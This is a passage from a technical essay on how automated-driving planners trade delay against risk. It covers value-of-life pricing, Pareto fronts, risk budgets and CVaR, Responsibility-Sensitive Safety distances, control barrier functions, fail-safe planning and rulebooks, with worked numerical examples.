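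If saving 10 seconds justifies an added 4.4-in-a-billion risk of death, one statistical life is worth 628,000 hours of delay, or about 72 years. Li and colleagues repeat an estimate that an automated car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as reliable as cars with human drivers. If that estimate uses the customary 95% confidence, it implies that cars with human drivers have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, saving 10 seconds would justify as much added risk as an ordinary car creates in about 650 metres.

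### Should designers state the rate openly?

The strongest argument for stating the rate is that every planner has one anyway. A car that moves faster than a crawl accepts some risk to save time, and if nobody calculates how much, different parts of the software can end up with different rates. Suppose a car waits 20 seconds at roundabouts to avoid a risk of 1 in a billion, but will not wait 2 seconds at crosswalks to avoid an equal risk. Reversing both decisions would save 18 seconds without increasing the total risk, but the designers can only notice this if they calculate the rates.

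Public bodies already trade time against lives openly, using stated values that critics can dispute. USDOT's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* states that the department uses values for both when it evaluates some new rules. The USDOT presentation works through a hypothetical $50 million project to replace a level crossing where trains delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes and seven people have died in ten years. The time saved is worth $403,155 a year and the deaths prevented $9.59 million. Over ten years, discounted at 7% a year, the total benefits are about 1.4 times the cost, while the time savings alone would cover only about 6% of it.

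One objection is that the rate is far more precise than the risk estimates it multiplies. To show with 95% confidence that a manoeuvre carries a fatality risk below 4.4 in a billion, a company would have to observe it about 680 million times without a death. A tenfold error in the estimated risk distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in the value of a life, and is harder to notice.

Another objection is that the official value reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves. A car can save its passenger 10 seconds by endangering a cyclist who gains nothing, so it matters who bears the risk as well as how large it is. These small risks also add up across a fleet. A billion trades at exactly this rate would save 2.8 million hours and kill between four and five people. Supporters would reply that speed limits make the same kind of trade, but a road authority answers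 to voters for that decision, and a company running cars for fares does not.

Companies also have reason to fear that a stated price will be used against them. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026), the US agency that oversees the safety of household goods, withdrew guidance on the value of a statistical life that it had issued less than two years earlier. It cited weaknesses in the evidence, a greater risk of litigation, and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation. It returned to its earlier method of setting such values, which it considers consistent with that of other agencies.

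These objections are reasons to choose the rate carefully and not to trust it too far, but most apply equally to an unstated rate. Leaving the rate unstated does not make the risk estimates more accurate or protect the cyclist. The fear of litigation applies only to a stated rate, but it is mainly the company's concern. There is therefore a strong case for calculating the rate and letting outsiders check it, but a much weaker one for copying official values into a planner and treating the result as safe.

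Passengers, too, limit how much weight safety can be given. Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that customers will give up only so much time, and that some would switch to a competitor if a car became known for arriving five minutes later. Too much caution can also be dangerous when other drivers do not expect it.

### An option that no weights select

Even with perfect knowledge of the weights, a weighted sum cannot reach every reasonable compromise. Suppose a car behind a slow tractor has three options, with costs for risk and delay in arbitrary units:

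- stay behind the tractor: (0, 10)
- overtake at once: (10, 0)
- wait briefly, then overtake: (6, 6)

The third option is on the Pareto front, because neither of the others is better on both goals. If risk has a weight of w and delay a weight of 1 − w, the three options score 10(1 − w), 10w and 6. Whatever w is, at least one of the first two scores is 5 or less, so the third option never has the lowest score. As w rises past 0.5, the car switches abruptly from overtaking at once to never overtaking.

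On a graph of risk against delay, the third option lies on the worse side of the straight line joining the first two. Sunberg and Kochenderfer state the general result that a weighted sum with positive weights finds only points on the convex hull of the front, the outline a taut string would follow around its best side. A weighted sum therefore cannot find points in a dent of the front.

This matters only if the designer cares about each trip and not just the average. A car that chose between the first two options by coin toss would average (5, 5) over many trips, which is better than (6, 6) on both goals, so a designer who cares only about averages loses nothing by using the weighted sum. The third option is attractive when no single trip should carry a risk or delay of 10, whatever the average.

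The remedy is to minimise one goal and cap the others. If the car minimises delay among the options with a risk of at most 7, the cap rules out overtaking at once, and the car chooses to wait briefly because that causes less delay than staying behind the tractor. Raising the cap from 0 to 10 selects each of the three options in turn, so the designer can see the whole front before choosing.

Caps on risk also have drawbacks. If the cap is 7, the car rejects an option with a risk of 7.01 however much time it would save. Every option may also exceed the cap, for instance when another driver has already created the danger, so the planner needs a rule for choosing the least bad one.

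### Looking for the front in recorded driving

In simulation, engineers can find the Pareto front by running the same task with different settings. In *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, Elayan and Kontar (2026) instead looked for it in recordings of real traffic in Washington, D.C. At four city intersections, cars that could drive themselves under certain conditions made left turns among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. On half a kilometre of freeway, 21 cars with driver assistance that a human has to supervise stayed in a single lane.

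Elayan and Kontar scored each tenth of a second from 0 to 1 on safety, efficiency and "interaction". For safety, a neural network estimated how much space is normal in similar circumstances, with an average error of 6.4 metres, and the score fell when the car was unusually close to someone. The efficiency score was higher when the car was close to the vehicle ahead and when the vehicle behind did not amplify the car's changes in speed. The interaction score measured only jerk and braking, so it is closer to a measure of comfort than of how well the car dealt with other people. Elayan and Kontar scaled each measure between its lowest and highest values in the same context, and filled in missing values from similar moments in the same set of recordings.

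They then looked for the Pareto front across all the moments and found 43 on it, or 0.23%. These moments averaged 0.92 for safety, 0.94 for efficiency and 0.76 for interaction, against 0.76, 0.80 and 0.50 for the rest. Elayan and Kontar conclude that automated cars rarely achieve all three goals at once and have the most room to improve on interaction.

The comparison does not support the first conclusion. A Pareto front is useful for judging a decision when it compares options the car could have chosen. A car turning left through a crowd could not have chosen the conditions of freeway driving, or those of the same intersection a minute later when it was empty. A low score may therefore reflect difficult traffic rather than poor driving. Scaling the measures within each context reduces the difference between city and freeway, but not between busy and quiet moments at one intersection.

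The small percentage is not evidence of poor driving either. It implies a total of about 18,700 moments, or roughly half an hour of driving. If each moment had three unrelated random scores, about 55 of them, or 0.29%, would be on the front on average. This expected share falls sharply as researchers collect more data, from 14% for 100 moments to 0.04% for 187,000. The high average scores of the 43 moments are also unsurprising, because the search selects moments with high scores.

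A single moment is also too short to judge a car by. A car that brakes hard to avoid a collision two seconds away scores badly as it brakes, even though braking is the right thing to do. A fairer test would compare whole manoeuvres that began in similar circumstances, or simulate what else the car could have done. Elayan and Kontar caution that the recordings cover few cars, only left turns in the city and mostly one lane on the freeway. Their published code could help others run such a test.

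### A budget for the probability of harm

A cap on risk is a risk budget. Its simplest form is a chance constraint:

minimise delay, subject to P(collision) ≤ δ

where P(collision) is the probability of a collision and δ is the budget. The planner can turn this into a distance. Suppose its estimate of a cyclist's sideways position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of half a metre. To keep the probability of contact at 1%, it must aim to pass 1.2 metres from the cyclist's estimated edge. For 0.1% it needs 1.5 metres, and for one in a million 2.4 metres. The last of these margins depends heavily on the shape of the error's distribution, and if large errors are more common than the normal curve predicts, the true probability may be far above one in a million.

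The designer must also decide what period the budget covers. With a limit of one in a million per manoeuvre, the risk could add up to almost 0.1% over 1,000 manoeuvres. If the budget covers the whole trip, the planner can divide it unevenly. It might use very little of it on an empty road, where caution adds almost no time, and save most of it for a busy junction where the car might otherwise wait for minutes.

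A chance constraint does not account for how severe the harm is. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) makes this criticism of methods that calculate only the probability of a harmful outcome. If one danger causes 1 unit of harm with probability 0.1, and another causes 100 units with probability 0.001, both have an expected harm of 0.1. A budget that caps the probability of any harm at 1% rejects the first and accepts the second, even though the second is a hundred times as bad when it occurs.

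### Averaging the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the harm over a chosen share of the worst cases. If Y is the harm and α is the share, the formula is

CVaR_α(Y) = min over s of [ s + (1/α) × E(max(Y − s, 0)) ]

where E denotes the average over all cases. The number s acts as a threshold. The formula starts from s, then adds the average amount by which harm exceeds it, divided by α to spread that excess over the worst cases alone. The best s marks the border of those cases.

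With α at 1%, the formula reaches its minimum for the first danger at s = 1, where no harm exceeds the threshold, so the CVaR is 1. For the second danger, the minimum is at s = 0, and the CVaR is 0.001 × 100 / 0.01 = 10. Averaging the worst 1% of cases directly also gives 10, because that 1% is made up of 0.1% with a harm of 100 and 0.9% with no harm.

| Cases in the average | Harm 1, probability 0.1 | Harm 100, probability 0.001 |
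|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 |

The choice of α therefore sets how much weight rare disasters get. When α is 100%, CVaR equals the expected harm, and as α shrinks, CVaR approaches the harm in the worst possible case. A related measure, value at risk, gives only the harm at the edge of the worst α of cases. When α is 1%, value at risk is zero for the second danger, because 99.9% of cases involve no harm.

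CVaR is harder to use than an average. Estimating it takes many examples of rare events, and 1,000 simulated trips contain only ten in the worst 1% and about one case of a harm that occurs once in a thousand trips. CVaR also complicates planning over time. At the start of a winter journey, the worst 1% of outcomes may all involve black ice. If the roads turn out to be clear, none of the remaining outcomes belongs to that group, so the original plan lets the car drive faster. But a planner that recalculates at that point finds a new worst 1% and returns to cautious driving. Chapman and colleagues describe several responses, such as committing to the original plan or keeping track of the harm so far. Their own method computes an upper limit on the CVaR of the worst breach of a safety boundary during a run, and solving one Markov decision process is enough to do this for any choice of α. They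 tested it on a temperature system and a stormwater system, not on vehicles.

A planner can also be made too averse to risk. Chapman and colleagues mention a method from the early 1970s that gives large costs exponentially more weight. If the aversion is set too high, some controllers reach a state known in the literature as "neurotic breakdown", in which every option has an infinite expected cost and the controller has no basis for choosing between them.

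### The price inside a budget

A constrained Markov decision process adds a harm budget to an ordinary Markov decision process, which models a sequence of decisions. The planner looks for the policy that minimises expected delay D while keeping expected harm H within the budget d. Chapman and colleagues describe related methods that limit a measure of risk, often CVaR, instead of expected harm.

One way to solve the problem is to bring the budget into the cost function and minimise

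D + λ × (H − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is at least zero. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary weighted sum with a weight of λ on harm. The algorithm starts with a guess, finds the best policy and checks its harm. If the policy exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises λ, and if it stays below, the algorithm lowers λ. At the solution, λ is the price of safety: the delay that the car would save, per unit of harm, if the designer loosened the budget slightly. If the car would stay within the budget anyway, the price is zero.

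Suppose a cautious policy causes a delay of 30 seconds and a fatality risk of 1 in a billion per trip, and a quick one causes 10 seconds and 5 in a billion. If the risk budget is 2 in a billion, the best solution is to use the quick policy on a random quarter of trips. The average risk is then exactly 2 in a billion and the average delay is 25 seconds. Tightening the budget by 1 in a billion would add 5 seconds to the average delay, so λ, the weight on risk, is 5 seconds per billionth. At that weight the two policies have equal scores, 30 + 5 and 10 + 25. The quick policy has the lower score at any smaller weight, and the cautious one does at any larger weight.

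A budget of 2 in a billion therefore implies a value for a statistical life, even if the designer finds it distasteful to put a price on safety. Five seconds at $21.80 an hour are worth 3 cents, and paying 3 cents to remove a risk of 1 in a billion amounts to about $30 million per life, more than twice the official figure. The random choice may seem just as distasteful, since a passenger would not want a lottery to decide how carefully the car drives. If the designer forbids random choice, the car has to be cautious on every trip and leaves the rest of the budget unused.

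The same reasoning explains when a penalty works like a cap. In the jerk penalty that Naidja and colleagues use, the parameter p sets how steeply the penalty starts to rise once jerk passes the limit. If the Pareto front has no dents and p is higher than the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the planner gains nothing by exceeding the limit. If p is lower, the planner exceeds the limit slightly whenever that reduces travel time or danger enough.

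A fixed weight on risk sets how much extra delay a car will accept for a given reduction in risk, so the risk it takes varies with conditions. At rush hour, when waiting for a wide gap takes a minute instead of ten seconds, the car accepts a narrower one. A fixed budget limits the risk however long the delay, so the car may wait for several minutes. With only a budget, however, a planner that minimises only delay will use up all the remaining risk allowance to save a tenth of a second. Designers can avoid this by weighting risk at all times and also capping the total.

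## Can safety be a condition that no other goal may break?

A risk budget still allows a planner to take some risk in exchange for time. Some engineers want a condition that no saving can override, so they write safety as a hard constraint. But other road users also make choices, so designers have to decide what a car can guarantee whatever those people do. The best-known attempt to do so is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules and formulas published in 2017 by researchers at Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

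### Not causing a crash

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), Intel's own account of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), describes a car in the middle lane of a crowded three-lane motorway. If a driver alongside steers into it, the car has nowhere to go. A car that had to guarantee it would never be in a crash could therefore never use the middle lane. RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash and will leave room for the mistakes that others can reasonably be expected to make.

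Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, lists the five rules behind this promise:

- do not hit the car in front
- do not cut in recklessly
- do not insist on your right of way
- be cautious where you cannot see far
- avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another

The third and fifth rules require a car to avoid a crash even when it is in the right. If another driver runs a red light, a car with a green light still has to stop if it can.

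Hasuo compares the rules to a contract. Each road user follows them and may assume that everyone else does too. If a collision happens, somebody broke a rule, and Hasuo suggests making that party liable. The proposal appeals to manufacturers, who do not know how far their liability extends, but only courts and legislators can make it law. It helps passengers less, because they suffer the same injuries whoever is at fault. In most of the incidents that Uber recorded before the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, and RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance.

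### The safe distance

For two cars in the same lane, RSS defines the smallest safe gap as

d = max(0, v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f))

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The terms have the following meanings:

- v_r × ρ is the distance that the rear car covers at its current speed during its response time ρ.
- ½ × a × ρ² is the extra distance if it happens to be accelerating at the rate a during that time.
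- (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) is the distance it then needs to stop, from its new, higher speed, if it brakes at the rate b_r.
- v_f² / (2 × b_f) is the distance that the front car covers while braking at b_f, the hardest braking that the designer assumes. The formula subtracts it because the front car does not stop on the spot.

If the gap falls below d, the rear car must make the "proper response". It starts to brake at b_r or harder within the time ρ, and keeps braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

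Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), ρ is 1 second, a is 3 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the four terms are 30, 1.5, 136.1 and 56.3 metres, and the safe gap is about 111 metres. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the third term halves and the gap shrinks to about 43 metres. The table shows how many five-metre cars one full lane could carry in an hour with such gaps. The third row uses example values that Hasuo quotes, and the last row uses a rule of thumb for drivers instead of RSS.

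| Assumptions at 30 m/s | Gap (m) | Cars per hour per lane |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 s, a = 3, b_r = 2 | 248 | 430 |
| ρ = 1 s, a = 3, b_r = 4 | 111 | 930 |
| ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2, b_r = 4 | 70 | 1,440 |
| ρ = 1 s, a = 3, b_r = 8 | 43 | 2,240 |
| 1.8 seconds behind the car in front | 54 | 1,830 |

The planner may not shorten the safe distance to save time, but its designers make that trade-off when they choose the parameters. Weast acknowledges this and describes the parameters as a balance between safety and usefulness that developers can adjust to local customs. A car that had to be safe behind any vehicle would have to assume that every car ahead brakes as hard as a racing car, and it would leave gaps so long that it slowed traffic and annoyed other drivers.

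Hasuo defines b_r as the rear car's hardest comfortable braking, but 4 m/s² is well above what most passengers prefer. At a comfortable 2 m/s², the lane would carry fewer than half as many cars as at 4 m/s².

Lorries have a further reason to drive close together, because each one reduces the air resistance on the other. In track tests that the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory published in 2014, two lorries driving about 6 to 23 metres apart together used roughly 4 to 6% less fuel. Under the RSS formula, a one-second response at 25 m/s (90 km/h) alone requires a gap of 25 metres, so the following lorry needs a radio link that signals immediately when the leader brakes. If the link cuts the response to 0.1 seconds and both lorries brake equally hard, a gap of 2.5 metres is enough. If the leader can brake at 6 m/s² and the follower only at 5, the safe gap grows to 13 metres. If the follower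 can brake only at 4, it grows to 29 metres, which is beyond the range of the tests. The saving therefore depends on knowing precisely how hard each lorry can brake.

### What the proofs cover

Hasuo, following the original publication, proves that a car which starts at the safe distance and carries out the proper response will not hit the car in front. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as the designer assumed and the rear car accelerates throughout its response time. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. The cars start apart, and the safe-distance formula ensures that they are still apart when the rear car stops, so they never touch.

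The proof requires the rear car to brake less hard than the front car, though the same argument works if the rates are equal, as in the 43-metre example. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study with an Intel co-author, shows how the formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder. In one case, both cars travel at 30 m/s, but the front car can brake only at 4 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero because the rear car needs less road to stop. However, the rear car gains 3.5 metres on the front car during its one-second response, and another 6.1 metres before their speeds are equal. The cars would therefore crash if the gap were less than 9.6 metres, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

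A computer can check a proof more strictly than a human reader. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, modelled RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about machines that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, both cars may accelerate or brake freely within their limits while the gap is safe, and the rear car must brake when it is not. They proved that no sequence of these choices leads to a collision. The key step was showing that the rear car's stopping point always stays behind the front car's.

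They also covered cars that meet head-on, for example on a narrow road, where both have to brake. If each drives at 10 m/s, responds within a second, may accelerate at 3 m/s² before braking, and brakes at 4 m/s², the safe gap is 65 metres. The theorems cover motion along a lane but not steering.

A theorem about a model doesn't apply to a car that behaves differently from the model. Strauss and Mitsch reduce this problem in two ways. They derive specific controllers from the general model and translate them into Python code by steps that preserve the proof. They also generate monitors, which compare measured motion with the model while the car drives. If a monitor raises an alarm, the proof no longer applies, but a crash won't necessarily follow.

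### Unknown brakes, roads and sensors

Koopman and colleagues argue that nobody knows the numbers in the formula exactly. The front car may have better tyres than the ones its manufacturer fitted, and the rear car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe gap at 30 m/s grows by 11 metres.

The road affects stopping distance even more. With a friction coefficient of 0.8 on a flat road, a car can brake at about 7.8 m/s² and stop from 50 km/h in 12 metres. On ice with a coefficient of 0.15 and a 5% descent, it can brake at only about 1 m/s² and needs almost 100 metres. On the same ice, a car on a descent steeper than 15% slides and cannot stop. Bends also reduce braking, because turning uses some of the tyres' grip. A car with 8 m/s² of grip that uses 6 for a bend has 5.3 left for braking.

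Designers could assume the worst value for every variable, but then a car on a dry motorway would have to leave the gap it would need on an icy hill. They could also put probabilities into the formula, but Koopman and colleagues object that this gives up much of the benefit of a proof. They propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small sets, such as "dry, flat and straight", each with its own limits and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right set, which makes the problem easier to state but doesn't remove it. For example, if a car meets a patch of ice halfway through an emergency stop, its proof no longer applies and it is too late to respond.

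The response time is also uncertain. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) examines a car that can send its trajectory planning to an outside computer. In 500 simulation runs for each arrangement, the researchers measured how long the system took to react to an object that suddenly appeared. They set ρ at 0.319 seconds for planning in the car and 0.450 seconds outside it. With a at 3 m/s² and b_r at 4 m/s², the difference adds 7 metres to the safe gap at 30 m/s. RSS requires the longest possible response time, but these values cover only 99% of the measurements. At ten planning cycles a second, the car would exceed the set value about once every ten seconds. The researchers consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will very probably be on time.

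All these calculations assume that the sensors have detected the car in front. Weast argues that a car should therefore have two independent sensing systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. If each fails dangerously in 2 of every 100,000 hours, about as often as a human driver causes an injury, he calculates that the probability of both failing in the same hour is 4 in 10 billion, provided their failures are independent. If just 1% of one system's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as thick fog, the joint probability is 500 times higher.

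Weast also claims that braking unnecessarily will not cause a crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance, though he notes that many don't. He argues more convincingly that if the software cannot decide whether an object is a vehicle or a bicycle, the car can plan for the worst reasonable behaviour of either. Uber's system in Tempe instead discarded its record of the pedestrian's past movements each time it changed the label.

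### Which standards use these assumptions?

People have advocated RSS in the development of standards, and Hasuo singles out one of these, IEEE 2846, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. It sets out the assumptions about other road users that developers of a safety model have to consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. It does not prescribe RSS or fix values for these assumptions, so two manufacturers could both follow it and leave very different gaps to the vehicle ahead.

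Other standards deal with the same uncertainty less directly. The SOTIF standard (safety of the intended functionality) sorts driving situations by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. Koopman and colleagues suggest that combining RSS with their small sets of conditions could enlarge the group of situations that developers know to be safe.

### Approaching the limit gradually

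Under RSS, a car may do anything while it is beyond the safe distance and must brake when it gets closer. Hasuo concedes that such braking can be harsh on passengers and waste fuel. A control barrier function avoids the abrupt change by restricting the car more as it nears the limit.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, apply the idea to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows down behind other cars. They measure the safety margin as

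h = D − τ × v

where D is the distance to the car in front, v is the car's own speed and τ is the time gap it must keep. They take τ as 1.8 seconds, from the rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h. The car is safe while h is at or above zero.

To keep it there, the controller limits how fast h may shrink. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, use a general form of this limit, and its simplest version is

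rate of change of h ≥ −κ × h

With κ at 0.1 per second, the car may use up at most 10% of its remaining margin per second. As the margin h approaches zero, the permitted rate of loss does too, so h never becomes negative.

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 50 metres behind another car travelling at a steady 20 m/s. The required distance is 1.8 × 25 = 45 metres, so h is 5 metres. The gap is closing at 5 m/s, and each 1 m/s² of braking reduces the required distance at 1.8 m/s. If κ is 0.1, h may shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s. To offset the other 4.5 m/s, the car must immediately brake at 4.5 / 1.8 = 2.5 m/s². If κ is 1, h may shrink at up to 5 m/s, so the car need not brake yet.

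A later start does not necessarily mean harder braking. If the driver has set a speed of 25 m/s and the controller never brakes more than it must, the braking develops as follows:

| κ (per second) | Braking begins | Hardest braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at once | 2.5 |
| 1 | at once, from zero | 1.3 |
| 10 | after 0.9 s | 2.3 |

The smallest value of κ makes the car react strongly while the margin is still positive, and the largest lets it use up most of the margin before it does so. All three values satisfy the same safety condition, but the middle one gives the gentlest ride.

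To combine safety with the driver's chosen speed v_d, Ames and colleagues solve a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints. In simplified form, the controller chooses an acceleration u and a shortfall δ that

minimise u² + p × δ²

subject to

2 × (v − v_d) × u ≤ −c × (v − v_d)² + δ

(v_front − v) − τ × u ≥ −κ × h

where v_front is the speed of the car in front. The first constraint makes the car approach its chosen speed at a rate set by c. It is soft, because the controller can always satisfy it by increasing δ and paying the penalty p. The second is the safety condition, which has no such allowance. A computer can solve problems of this kind very fast. Similar controllers have run on walking robots and scale cars at 200 to 1,000 cycles a second.

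In a simulation by Ames and colleagues, a car reached its set speed of 22 m/s, then slowed to match the speed of the car ahead, and always kept the 1.8-second gap. However, it accelerated and braked beyond typical comfort limits, because the programme did not rule that out.

### When no command satisfies every constraint

Adding a comfort limit can leave the programme without a solution. Suppose a car at 22 m/s is closing on one that travels at a steady 10 m/s, and the 1.8-second rule requires a gap of 40 metres. Once the gap has shrunk to 40 metres, the car has no margin left and must brake at 6.7 m/s², which is more than a comfort limit of 2.5 m/s² allows. Ames and colleagues solve this by redefining the margin to include the distance that gentle braking needs. The car then begins braking at 51 metres instead of 40, and both constraints hold throughout. The comfort limit therefore requires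 a longer gap, as it does in RSS.

This remedy works only if the car starts with enough distance. If another driver cuts in 20 metres ahead, also at 25 m/s, h drops to −25 metres. With κ at 1, the condition requires braking at 13.9 m/s², which is physically impossible. With κ at 0.1, it requires a mild 1.4 m/s², and the gap recovers slowly. A designer can use one value of κ inside the safe region and another outside it, or rank the constraints in advance to decide which one to relax.

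Small errors can also push a car past the limit. Xu and colleagues prove that under small disturbances, the car still returns to a slightly larger region around the safe one. For example, if the sensors overestimate the speed of the car in front by 0.5 m/s, h can settle as low as −0.5/κ. The car is then half a metre too close when κ is 1, but 5 metres too close when κ is 0.1, so the smaller κ is less robust even though it looks more cautious.

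*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial by researchers who develop these methods, lists further difficulties. There is no general method for finding a valid barrier function, particularly when brakes and motors have limits or the model of the machine is uncertain. If the margin h were simply the distance to the car in front, braking would not immediately change how fast h changes, only how fast that rate itself changes, and the condition would need a more complicated form. The basic method also picks the best command for the present moment only, which may lead the car into a situation where every option is bad. The tutorial describes versions that also check future movements.

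### Comparing safety filters

A barrier function can also serve as a safety filter, a component that passes on the planner's command if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with the nearest safe command. Designers can then use any planner, including a neural network that nobody can fully inspect.

*Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions* (Wei and Liu, 2019) compared four existing methods in simulation. The robots ranged from a simple ball to a jointed arm, and each had to reach a series of goals while a simulated person did the same nearby. The barrier function and the safe set algorithm did best. The barrier function intervened often but gently, and suited situations that were fairly safe to begin with. The safe set algorithm, which acts only once the robot has crossed the safety limit, intervened rarely but sharply, and did better in more dangerous situations. Wei and Liu combined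 the two into a new method that also acts only after the robot crosses the limit, but adjusts its correction to the size of the breach. It had the best results for safety and efficiency in the vast majority of tests. However, Wei and Liu designed both the method and the benchmark, and the simulated person did not flinch or freeze when a robot swerved, as a real person might.

In a newer comparison, Dehler and colleagues used RSS to decide when a real car may plan its trajectory on an outside computer. If the gap is too short for the slower response of outside planning but still long enough for switching back, the car prepares to plan on board again. They compared this method in six simulated traffic scenarios with two others, one that considered only location and network quality and one that also checked the outside computer's data. The RSS method used the outside computer less in most scenarios,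 but it also used it for much less time in situations that RSS classes as dangerous. Some improvement was almost certain, because the researchers measured danger with the same rules that their method enforces.

They also made eight test drives in Ulm, Germany, where a second car deliberately created critical situations. The preparation stage avoided an unnecessary switch seven times and made a necessary one quicker six times. Four times, the situation became dangerous too suddenly for any preparation. The drives show that the method works in traffic, but eight are far too few to show an effect on crashes.

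### Always keeping a safe way out

Fail-safe planning, which Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, developed at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, checks whole trajectories instead of single commands. In each planning cycle, the software

1. takes the trajectory that the ordinary planner intends to follow
2. computes every place that other road users could reach by moving legally, allowing for measurement errors
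3. looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off from the intended one, avoids all those places and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing in a safe area or following another car at a safe distance
4. releases the first part of the intended trajectory if it finds such an exit, and otherwise makes the car follow the exit it found in the previous cycle

The proof works by induction. The car starts in a safe state, such as standing still. In every cycle it either finds a new way out or still has the old one, which remains valid because the earlier prediction covered everything others could legally do. Even if the computer crashes, the car can follow the way out stored in its memory. Pek adds that manufacturers would need to certify only this checking layer under ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, and could update the planner freely.

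The safety layer brakes only at the last moment when the car still has a safe way out, so the braking can be harsh. Pek tested the method on traffic recorded around Munich, using one planner that ignored all other road users. In a left turn, the safety layer still kept the car safe, but the car braked at up to 6 m/s². When a pedestrian crossed the road, the car averaged 6.36 m/s with this planner and 6.09 m/s with a sensible one, so relying on the safety layer made the car slightly faster but presumably less pleasant to ride in.

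The pedestrian case also shows a weakness in the guarantee, which covers only legal behaviour. The man was looking at his phone and stepped into the road in front of the car, which the method's legal rules forbid. Pek had removed that rule for this test so that the method would anticipate him, and suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to remove it. With the rule in place, the proof would have assumed that the man would not step out. The woman in Tempe also crossed where drivers might not expect it, so a guarantee against all legal behaviour might not have protected her.

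Pek tested a BMW 7-series more than a hundred times on a fenced track, sometimes with simulated vehicles and pedestrians, and reports that the car executed only safe trajectories. The passenger study instead used a stationary BMW simulator, in which 31 people steered through five dangerous motorway situations, such as traffic jams and cars cutting in. Adaptive cruise control handled the speed, with and without the safety layer. Pek reports that people felt significantly safer and more comfortable with the layer.

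This result is encouraging, but it does not show whether the interventions are comfortable, because a stationary simulator tilts the picture when the car brakes but nobody feels the deceleration or jerk. The comparison was also uneven, because only the version with the safety layer received information about cars cutting in. People may have preferred that version because of the extra information rather than the safety guarantee.

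### Cars that yield for ever

A parked car satisfies every safety condition described so far, so these conditions allow a car to wait indefinitely for a gap in traffic. Suppose a car is joining a lane where everyone drives at 30 m/s, and it must keep the RSS distance of 111 metres both ahead and behind. It needs a gap of about 228 metres between two cars. If 1,000 cars pass per hour at random intervals, about one gap in nine is long enough. At 2,000 cars per hour, only about one in 75 is. Other drivers may also learn that the car always gives way, and take advantage of this by going first.

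Weast responds by choosing less pessimistic assumptions. With the 43-metre distance, the car needs a space of only 92 metres, but it relies on every driver braking hard and promptly. Pek instead lets the car begin a manoeuvre as long as it can still abandon it. In a lane change in dense Munich traffic, the car started to move over while keeping a trajectory back to its own lane, and completed the change without needing that trajectory. In the left turn, even the car with the reckless planner stopped for less than two seconds. Pek concludes from the recorded traffic that the method is not overly conservative. But recorded drivers cannot react to the car, so these tests cannot show whether drivers on the road would close the gap or take advantage of the car's caution.

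Another approach is to require progress as well as safety. Garg and colleagues describe controllers that must stay within a safe region and also reach a goal by a fixed time. They prove this is possible from certain starting positions, and there are fewer of these when the deadline is shorter or the motors and brakes are weaker. At a busy junction, though, meeting a deadline also depends on whether other drivers let the car in.

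## Can goals be ranked instead of weighed?

A car that may never break its safety conditions can wait forever at a busy junction, and those conditions give it no guidance when every option breaks one of them. Some designers of cars, and of one collision-avoidance system for fighter aircraft, therefore rank the goals, so that the machine may break a rule only to keep a more important one. The simplest ranking is a lexicographic order. Just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match, a car compares two trajectories on its second rule only when they do equally well on the first.

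### Rules, scores and priorities

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rulebook as a set of rules with a priority order. Censi and colleagues developed the idea for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome follows the rule and rises the further the outcome breaks it. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), for example, a car that strays up to 1 metre over a lane line scores 1 on the rule to stay in its lane.

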